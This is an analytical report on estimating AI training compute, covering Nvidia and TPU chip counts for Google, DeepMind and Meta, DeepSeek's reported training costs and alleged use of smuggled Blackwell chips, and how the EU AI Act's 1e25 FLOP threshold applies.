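Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Subtracting sales of the newer Blackwell chips and the weaker versions for China leaves roughly $78 billion for the Hopper generation. At 2024 prices of $25,000 to $32,000 per Hopper, that comes to 2.4 million to 3.1 million chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since given figures that can be used to check the method. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total is 2% too low. In H100-equivalents it is about 7% too low, because the model undercounts Blackwells, each of which does about 2.5 times the work of a Hopper.

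The next step is to assign the chips to buyers. Nvidia doesn't say what each customer bought, but it has said repeatedly that the largest cloud companies account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 9.3% of Nvidia's total revenue to Meta and 5.6% to Google's parent company, Alphabet, while the market research firm Omdia estimated 224,000 chips for Meta and 169,000 for Google in 2024. From these figures, Epoch AI settled on 11% of data-centre revenue for Meta and 8% for Google.

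For 2025, Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's sales to about 13%. At 11%, the fraction of Meta's capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen that year, which is hard to believe when AI was driving the increase in Meta's spending. Epoch AI also raised Google's share to 9% so that the buyers' shares would add up to Nvidia's own totals. It then added 3–6% to the biggest buyers' chip counts because they pay less per chip.

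Meta also buys chips from AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, and these make up about a fifth of its fleet. The evidence for these purchases is thinner. Omdia estimated that Meta accounted for half of all sales of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, and Epoch AI applied that share to 2025, with a range of 30–60%.

Meta's target is a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate of its chips. In January 2024 the company said it aimed to have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that it had the equivalent of 603,000 in Nvidia chips alone, but the target covered all of Meta's chips, and including AMD's raises the estimate to 829,000. Meta never confirmed what total it reached.

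### Google's TPUs have no market price

About three-quarters of Google's computing capacity is in TPUs, which Google designs and buys from the chipmaker Broadcom. Until 2026 nobody else could buy them, so there was no market price by which to divide Google's spending to estimate the number of chips.

Epoch AI estimated Google's spending on custom chips from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025, of which around 65%, or $13 billion, came from custom chips. Google probably accounted for about 90% of that, so it spent roughly $12 billion.

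For the price, Epoch AI added up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, and then allowed for Broadcom's profit:

**price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,750 to make would sell for about $4,400. The median estimates are $4,100 for the TPUv6e, a chip from late 2024, and $12,000 for the newer TPUv7. Outside estimates for the TPUv7 range from $8,000 to $13,000.

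Google's $12 billion would buy 2.9 million TPUv6e chips or one million TPUv7s, so the result depends heavily on which models Broadcom was making. Google publishes little about this, and Epoch AI relied mainly on conversations with experts. When Epoch AI revised its model to assume Google had moved to advanced TPUs sooner, estimated TPU compute rose by 36%, although the number of chips rose by only 5% and their cost by 3%. The 90% interval for Google's TPU fleet extends only about 22% either side of the estimate, which is probably too narrow given that one change of assumptions moved the estimate by more than that.

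TPU ownership is also becoming harder to assign. Epoch AI attributes every TPU made through 2025 to Google, but expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of those made in 2026. The Standard's *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat* (2026) reports that Google recorded its first revenue from direct TPU sales in the second quarter of 2026. These sales might eventually give outsiders a market price for TPUs.

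### Chips sold but not yet running

A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in transit, in storage or waiting for a building. Epoch AI estimates that this deployment lag is between half a quarter and two quarters, with a middle value of one quarter. It also estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter and 12 million if it was two.

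The lag matters so much because fleets are growing quickly. Google's grew 3.7-fold in 2025, from 1.36 million H100-equivalents to 4.98 million. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, Google bought 28% of the year-end fleet in the last quarter and 48% in the last two. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 69% of Google's chips were running at the end of the year, with an interval of 55–88%. Meta's fleet grew more slowly, so the same lag leaves a higher share running (74%).

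The evidence for the lag comes mostly from CoreWeave. In May 2025 the company said its hardware began earning revenue about three months after delivery. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, it said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells "within weeks" of getting access to the buildings. Epoch AI accordingly shortened its assumed lag for CoreWeave from a full quarter in early 2025 to 0.4 quarters by the end of the year. Google and Meta may be faster or slower. Nvidia can also record a sale when it delivers chips to a server assembler, weeks before the data-centre owner receives the hardware, and CoreWeave's three months wouldn't include that time.

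Delays sometimes affect the whole industry. In early 2025, many racks of Nvidia's GB200s that cloud companies had already received reportedly overheated, which delayed their use by months. Anyone who applied the usual lag between delivery and use that spring would have overestimated how many chips were running. Epoch AI argues that such problems can't last long without hurting sales, because customers stop buying chips they can't install. Strong sales in later quarters are therefore decent evidence that the backlog had cleared.

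Using one lag for every chip can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a fleet triples in a year, and a third of the new chips start work at once while the rest wait twelve months. At the end of the year, 56% of the fleet would be running, but an analyst who applied a twelve-month lag to every chip would estimate 33%.

### DeepMind's 1.58 million

Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind at the end of 2025 covers research, training and all inference with its models, whether for consumers or businesses.

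| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned by Google | 1.23 million H100e | 0.95–1.58 million |
| TPUs owned by Google | 3.73 million H100e | 3.07–4.55 million |
| Total owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million |
| Share running | 69% | 55–88% |
| Share of running chips allocated to DeepMind | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million H100e | 1.01–2.55 million |

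The 46% starts from a statement by Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, that around half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. DeepMind has a claim on both halves. Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses as well as renting chips to companies such as Anthropic, and the other half includes DeepMind's research and the consumer versions of Gemini. So the calculation needs two more shares:

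**0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46**

The 35% is DeepMind's share of the Cloud half, which had about 1.7 million running H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reasoned that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and that Anthropic probably had under a million H100-equivalents for all its inference. Business use of Gemini should therefore have taken less than a million, or at most about 60% of the Cloud half. This is an upper limit and gives little indication of how far below it the true figure lies. The model's range is 20–61%.

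The 57% is DeepMind's share of the internal half, with a range of 40–81%. DeepMind is Google's flagship AI division, which suggests a high share. But Google also uses machine learning for advertising, search, maps, translation and self-driving cars, and its advertising business is about as large as Meta's. Epoch AI says both shares involve "significant guesswork".

If the errors are independent, DeepMind's share of Google's running chips accounts for about 63% of the final uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, the deployment lag for 25%, and the number of chips owned for 12%. DeepMind's exact share is therefore the most useful figure Google could publish. It would narrow the interval to roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million, while an exact count of the chips Google owns would barely change it.

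Satellite images of every Google site could show how many of the buildings were running, but not which division was using the chips inside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts one of Google's Nebraska sites at 199,000 H100-equivalents but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

### Other evidence suggests a larger share

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone, presumably including research, takes about 40% of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement. Training isn't part of Google Cloud, so the 40% would have to come out of the internal half, leaving only 10% of Google's compute for consumer Gemini, the AI summaries in search results, advertising and everything else. In Epoch AI's central case, DeepMind's research and consumer inference together get only about 29%.

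Part of the conflict may come from the units, since Ashkenazi's "around half" could refer to power, money or computing capacity. Suppose the 44% cost advantage that SemiAnalysis gives the TPUv7 held for all of Google's TPUs, and that all of Google's Nvidia chips were in the Cloud half. If Cloud's half was measured in money, it would contain only about 40% of the computing capacity. The internal side would have 60%, enough for DeepMind's 40% and another 20% for other uses. This is the most favourable case, since Google surely uses some Nvidia chips internally, but it shows that both statements could be true.

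Alphabet's accounts give a rough idea of DeepMind's research spending. The company reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it says primarily reflects shared AI research and development. This came to $16.76 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. Epoch AI thinks the AI portion was running at perhaps $15–20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and that DeepMind's compute cost Google less than $1 per H100e-hour, since Google pays no cloud provider's profit. If half of the money went on compute at $1 an hour:

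**$17.5 billion × 0.5 ÷ ($1 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1.0 million H100e**

A third of Google's AI research money would pay for 670,000 chips, and two-thirds would pay for 1.3 million. The larger number is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of 40%, or 1.37 million, of the chips running at the end of 2025. The spending could support that estimate, but only if Google spends most of its AI research money on compute or pays well under $1 an hour per chip. Both are possible, but Google hasn't disclosed either figure.

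Even one million H100-equivalents for research would slightly exceed the central case's total for DeepMind's research and consumer inference. Together, the two pieces of evidence make a figure above 1.58 million more likely than one below it, but they don't justify going outside the interval. Adding SemiAnalysis's 40% to the central estimate for business inference gives about 2 million, excluding consumer use.

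The expense line is a poor guide to quarterly changes in DeepMind's compute use, because it also includes legal settlements, philanthropy and some staff costs. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports an operating loss of $7.66 billion under this heading for the third quarter of 2026, compared with expenses of $5.4 billion in the first quarter. DeepMind may have used much more compute, but a large settlement or higher pay would also raise the figure.

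Applying the 46% to 2026 would also be risky because DeepMind's research reportedly has first claim on computing capacity. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said so in an interview that EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) dates to 20 October. According to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*, he accepted that Google Cloud loses some sales as a result but didn't say how much. Ashkenazi had said in February that Cloud would get just over half of the compute in 2026. The two statements can both be true if DeepMind's gains come from Google's other internal uses, or if Cloud would otherwise have had even more.

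Google has also started renting chips from others. Epoch AI reports a deal for 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents, starting in October 2026. From then on, an estimate based only on the chips Google owns will understate the compute available to it.

### Meta's lab and its recommendation systems

At Meta, the main competitors for the chips are the recommendation systems that choose which posts and advertisements each user sees. These systems are now large AI models trained on thousands of GPUs. They support an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year, so Meta has good reason to give them a lot of compute.

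Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that 1.72 million were running. It assigns 52% of the running chips, or 892,000, to Meta's lab. It then adds about 91,000 for chips that Meta may have rented. This amount is uncertain because Meta signed several large cloud contracts late in the year but may not have been using any of them by December. The median estimate for the lab is 996,000, with a 90% interval of 606,000 to 1.64 million.

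Meta's 52% is supported by even less evidence than DeepMind's 46%. Industry analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommendation systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added that year to its AI lab. Epoch AI calls its own range of 33–80% "vibe-sy".

In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital expenditure for the year would go to its core business, not to generative AI. Its AI lab could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because the core business also needs things other than AI chips. Suppose 70% of Meta's capital expenditure went on AI and 51% went to the core business, including everything unrelated to AI. Recommendation systems would then account for 21% of total spending, or 30% of AI spending, leaving the lab with the other 70% of AI spending.

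Meta could narrow the range most by publishing how it splits its running chips between the lab and recommendation systems. That would reduce the range to about 0.7 to 1.3 million. Much of the remaining uncertainty would come from the number of chips owned, the deployment lag and the cloud contracts.

### Meta's 100,000-chip cluster and a run on 32,000

In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would use it to train frontier models. The cluster held roughly 15% of Meta's AI compute at the time, and Meta's AI lab presumably had other chips too, so Epoch AI considered it very likely that the lab's share of the company's compute was above 20% in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is 45%.

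The cluster would have been much less useful for estimating a particular model's compute. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 was for Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released. According to Epoch AI, that run used 32,000 H100s. An outsider who assumed Meta had used the whole cluster would have overestimated the chip count threefold. For a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the estimate would have been 3.1e26 FLOP instead of 9.8e25. The same assumption would have caused only a 1.5-fold error for Llama 3.1 405B.

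An estimate that started from the chips Meta had bought would have been even worse. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2024.

| What is counted | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips Meta owned | 829,000 |
| Chips running | 562,000 |
| Chips available to Meta's AI lab | 248,000 |
| The announced cluster | 100,000 |
| Chips used to train Llama 4 Behemoth | 32,000 |

Meta owned about 26 times as many H100-equivalents as it used for the run. An outsider who knew the lab's exact share of those chips would still have overestimated the number used by a factor of nearly eight, and would also have had to guess how long Meta trained the model.

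## DeepSeek: a published training cost and a disputed chip fleet

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, reported that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. SemiAnalysis responded that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips and that its servers had cost well over $1 billion. Both figures can be true, because the first is the rental value of one training run and the second is the purchase price of the company's fleet. In the public argument over them in January 2025, many readers thought one had to be wrong.

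### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
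| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, so the total GPU time equals about 57 days of running the whole cluster. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the dollar figure is a notional cost rather than an amount it paid.

The total excludes earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek says in the same paragraph. It probably also excludes some work on other models. DeepSeek used the outputs of a model from its R1 series to help teach V3 to reason, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training could hardly cover developing that model.

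### What SemiAnalysis counted

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated the fleet at around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with many more H20s on order. (The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China.) They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from, and the two used them for trading and inference as well as research and training.

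| What is counted | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The V3 run, at a rental price | 2,048 for 57 days | $5.6 million |
| Buying the chips for that run, at $38,000 each installed | 2,048 | $78 million |
| SemiAnalysis's fleet | About 50,000 | $1.6 billion |

In the first two rows, the purchase price is 14 times the rental value of the same chips. The fleet is about 24 times as large as the cluster, which is similar to the ratio between Meta's whole fleet and its run for Llama 4 Behemoth.

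Patel and colleagues call the $6 million figure wrong as a total cost of developing the model, but DeepSeek never claimed it was one. They also object that it leaves out the cost of owning the hardware, which is a little unfair because a rental price of $2 an hour already includes the owner's costs for the hours used. Their better objection is that V3 relied on a lot of earlier research. For example, DeepSeek's more efficient form of attention took several months to develop.

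### Checking the run without DeepSeek's chip-hours

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP**

At their rated 16-bit speed, H800s could perform 9.5e24 FLOP in 2.664 million GPU-hours. The V3 run used 35% of that capacity, the same share as Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Llama took about 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3, and that some people doubted DeepSeek's numbers. But Llama also needed about 11.5 times as many operations. V3 took fewer GPU-hours because each token passed through a much smaller active network. DeepSeek's chips did no more useful arithmetic per hour than Meta's, even though DeepSeek did most of the work in 8-bit and Meta worked in 16-bit.

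*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result, predicting 2.9e24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. It starts from a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3. The rule is unreliable for models of this kind, so this estimate gives little independent support for DeepSeek's token count. For V4-Flash, a later DeepSeek model that trained on 32 trillion tokens, the rule would give under 6 trillion.

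So the reported hours were enough to train the reported model without a secret cluster. Anyone can confirm the model's size, because DeepSeek published the weights (the values of its parameters). The number of tokens is harder to confirm, partly because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic. Training on twice as many tokens in the same hours would have used 69% of the chips' 16-bit capacity, which is hard to believe, but only 35% of their 8-bit capacity, which is ordinary.

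DeepSeek could also have understated the hours. If the true figure was twice as high, utilisation was 17% of the 16-bit rating, which is low but still within the range that Denain and Wu assumed for H800s. A tenfold understatement would mean that DeepSeek wasted nearly all of its scarce chips' capacity, which contradicts what it has published about its engineering. The check can't detect an error that changes tokens and hours by the same factor, or an abandoned earlier run that DeepSeek left out. It also can't show which chips DeepSeek used, since an H100 has the same rated speed as an H800.

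### How good is the evidence for 50,000 chips?

The fleet estimate comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to clients, so outsiders can't check most of its inputs. There is little public evidence beyond High-Flyer's 2021 purchase of 10,000 A100s, an older chip, and DeepSeek's claim in job advertisements that it had access to tens of thousands of GPUs. The cost estimate has also changed. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* quotes what seems to be an earlier version of the article, which gives the same 50,000 chips but a server cost of about $1.3 billion.

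Even if the count of 50,000 Hoppers is right, it doesn't mean 50,000 H100s, as Patel and colleagues themselves point out. Nvidia rates the H20 at only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed. If the 30,000 chips whose type Patel and colleagues don't specify were all H20s, the fleet was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. If those H20s were still on order, the fleet was equivalent to 20,000 H100s.

The 10,000 H100s are the most disputed part of the fleet. Patel and colleagues attribute the fleet's size mainly to the lag in US export controls, which gave Chinese companies time to buy chips before each ban. That lag can explain the A100s, H800s and H20s, which were all legal when Nvidia first sold them to China, but not the H100s, which the controls covered almost from their launch. US officials also suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s, but Nvidia has said that DeepSeek used H800s delivered before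 the restrictions took effect, as The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports. Nvidia's statement concerns the chips behind one model, so it doesn't rule out H100s elsewhere in the fleet.

A fleet of that size is also surprisingly large compared with the compute used for V3. Renting 20,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour would cost $350 million, and the cost of the V3 run would be 1.6% of that. If final runs took 12–23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, V3 would imply a research fleet of only 1,400 to 2,600 chips. Trading, inference and other models could explain some of the difference. But the gap is some reason to suspect that the estimate is too high, or that much of the fleet belonged in practice to High-Flyer.

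DeepSeek's next disclosure also covered a single model. In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the paper on DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. The supplementary material put R1's training cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* adds that DeepSeek used 512 H800s and that the January version of the paper omitted these details.

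At $2 an hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total. *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, a weaker source, gives 198 hours for a preliminary model called R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1 itself, which on 512 chips comes to 142,000 chip-hours. Patel and colleagues had argued that DeepSeek did not disclose R1's compute because the amount would reveal a larger fleet than its account suggested. The published amount does not reveal a larger fleet, though like V3's it covers only the reported runs. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s to prepare a smaller prototype, which is at least consistent with High-Flyer's 2021 purchase.

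### Chips missing from the purchase records

For Google and Meta, Epoch AI could divide Nvidia's sales among the buyers. This method fails for a Chinese developer because the buyer in Nvidia's records may not be the user. Nvidia's revenue includes smuggled chips as sales to companies in other countries, and rented chips belong to the cloud provider. In both cases the worldwide total is still correct, but the developer's share is too low.

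The errors could be large. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nvidia maintains that Megaspeed's data centres are legitimate, and nobody has established where the other 50,000 or so are. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee describes smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspector arrived.

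Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggling in two ways. The first adds up the chips that, according to indictments and journalists, left the legal supply chain, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then lowers that total to account for allegations that may be false and shipments that may not have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The largest source of uncertainty is the detection rate, which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

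The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For most periods, Epoch AI assumes that a seller's yearly volume is between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers, which brings the estimate to about 700,000 chips.

Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000, roughly a third of AI compute in China. The 90% interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than either method's interval, partly because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two. That is justified only if their errors are largely independent, but both methods rely on some of the same smuggling cases.

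The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Trade statistics give another rough check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips as in the largest alleged smuggling case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have reached China through Malaysia alone.

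None of this includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way.

| Source | What it estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, cited by Epoch AI | Compute smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
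| Epoch AI | Compute smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Compute that could be rented from abroad | – | 670,000–9 million H100e |

The last row gives bounds, not a 90% interval. Its upper end is closer to what is available to rent than to an estimate of actual use. Its lower end happens to be almost the same as Epoch AI's median for smuggling, but the two count different chips.

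National totals are little help in estimating DeepSeek's fleet. A few thousand of Nvidia's newest chips could train a model like V3 in weeks, yet they would make up only about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. Estimates of Nvidia chips also leave out Chinese-made ones. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that Chinese developers use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely to pre-train large models, so leaving them out matters more when estimating a developer's fleet than when estimating the compute for a final training run.

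### V4: three times the compute, on newer chips

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives their sizes and token counts, so the rule of six applies again. The last two columns assume that an H800 would do as much useful arithmetic per hour as it did for V3.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 | 2.7 million | $5.3 million |
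| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 | 7.9 million | $16 million |

These figures cover only pre-training. V4's post-training was more elaborate than V3's. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model on what the specialists had learned. Applying the rule of six to pre-training tokens leaves out all of this post-training compute.

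DeepSeek probably did not train V4-Pro on H800s. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwells, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) gives the number as 2,000 to 2,300. It also quotes Nvidia calling the alleged smuggling "far-fetched" and mentions a denial by DeepSeek, without saying where DeepSeek made it. If they ran at the same share of their rated speed as V3's training chips, that many Blackwells could have pre-trained V4-Pro in about two months, so the reported number is plausible.

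Better evidence came in November 2026, when Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published an analysis of the weights of several Chinese models through his group Unemployment Labs. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and a chip's processing units divide that work. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a small example. If 48 workers take turns, the first one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers it fills positions 1, 41 and 81. The pattern therefore depends on the number of processing units, which is 132 for Hoppers, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300.

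Training overwrites most of these numbers, but some survive, such as those in the rows for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched for settings that would reproduce the surviving numbers, then tested the results on real chips. According to the Russian report *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in V3, and a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows in V4-Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. The method also correctly identified the hardware used for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

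This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting values on a Blackwell. The evidence is weaker for V4-Pro, because an AMD chip with some of its units switched off could leave the same pattern, although DePue thinks this very unlikely. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) notes that DePue's public code did not include V4-Pro's data as of 14 November and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DeepSeek could also have created the starting values on a Blackwell and trained on other chips. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the pattern "supports, without proving" that Blackwells did the training.

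The method can't settle the older argument over whether DeepSeek trained V3 on legal H800s or banned H100s. As Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) points out, the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern in a model's weights.

The weights also don't show how many chips DeepSeek used. DePue's estimate of 3,000 Blackwells for V4-Pro is based on the model's size, its training data, and assumptions about duration and efficiency. Over two to three months, 3,000 GB200s would need to run at only 17–25% of their rated 16-bit speed to perform 9.7e24 FLOP. If DeepSeek matched the 35% it reached with V3, 1,400 to 2,200 chips would have been enough. The researchers say they are not confident in their chip counts.

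They also value the largest clusters at $200 million to $300 million each, or about $70,000 per chip. Financial Express quotes them as saying that this covers "only the final training runs", but the figure is again a purchase price. Renting 3,000 GB200s for two to three months at SemiAnalysis's 2025 price of $3.30 per chip per hour would cost $14 million to $21 million.

The type of chip is weak evidence of where DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the smugglers in The Information's account preferred eight-chip servers because they are easier to move. That fits the use of smuggled chips for V4-Flash, whose weights match a B200 or B300. V4-Pro's weights match a GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia typically sells in 72-chip racks that can weigh more than 1,500 kg each. These racks would have been easier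 to rent abroad than to smuggle.

But at least one of these racks reached China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre, and that a Chinese company had listed the rack by serial number as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. Nothing links that site to DeepSeek. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, a US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, but did not say how DeepSeek had obtained them.

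## The EU's compute threshold: what a regulator could establish from outside

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still gives this original figure. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7e24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold.

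Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. But a regulator that doubts a developer's figure, or never received one, has to estimate the compute from outside like anyone else.

### What counts towards the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

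| Activity | Counts towards the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating training data that isn't public, including samples later thrown away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights went into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model whose outputs taught this one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
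| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

This total is larger than the final training run but usually far smaller than R&D compute. It also defines which compute legally counts toward GPT-5. If OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5, the total includes the compute used to generate that data but not the compute used to train the larger model.

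V4-Pro probably exceeds 1e25 FLOP, but DeepSeek's published figures don't prove it. The 9.7e24 FLOP figure covers only pre-training and leaves out attention. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that a more detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B came out about 6% above the rule of six. The same correction would put V4-Pro over the threshold, though it may be too large because DeepSeek's form of attention takes less compute. Post-training adds more compute. DeepSeek may be able to leave out the training of its specialist models, since V4-Pro learned from them by distillation, but it would have to count the compute used to generate their text for that purpose.

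The guidelines are broader than Erben and colleagues recommended in at least two respects. They would have left out synthetic data, because anyone can reuse it and an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote it. In their example of ten models of 1e25 FLOP each, combined into one mixture-of-experts model, they would count only the largest (1e25 FLOP), whereas the guidelines seem to add all ten (1e26 FLOP).

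The Commission treats all of a developer's work on a model after its large pre-training run begins as development of the same model. A model can therefore cross the threshold months after its release, through updates that outsiders would not think of as training runs.

### A 30% margin and a factor of three

The guidelines offer the two methods used in the cases above. Their hardware-based method calculates compute from chips and time, and their architecture-based method calculates it from parameters and training tokens. Developers may choose any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%.

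The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so the legal count differs from the economic one. A developer that trains in 8-bit can reach the threshold in about half the chip-hours it would need in 16-bit.

A developer must estimate the total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure in FLOP to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. The Commission's example is 2.3e25. With a 30% margin, the true value could be between 1.6e25 and 3.0e25, so the second digit adds very little information.

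Outsiders' estimates are rarely close to that precise. The table shows how far an estimate must be from 1e25 for its range of error to exclude the threshold. For Epoch AI's three labels, an estimate that far away gives roughly 95% confidence that the model is above or below the threshold, but the Commission gives no confidence level for its 30% margin.

| Who made the estimate | Margin of error | Clearly above 1e25 | Clearly below 1e25 |
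|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under the guidelines | 30% | Over 1.4e25 | Under 7.7e24 |
| Epoch AI, *Confident* | Factor of 3 | Over 3e25 | Under 3.3e24 |
| Epoch AI, *Likely* | Factor of 10 | Over 1e26 | Under 1e24 |
| Epoch AI, *Speculative* | Factor of 31 | Over 3.1e26 | Under 3.2e23 |

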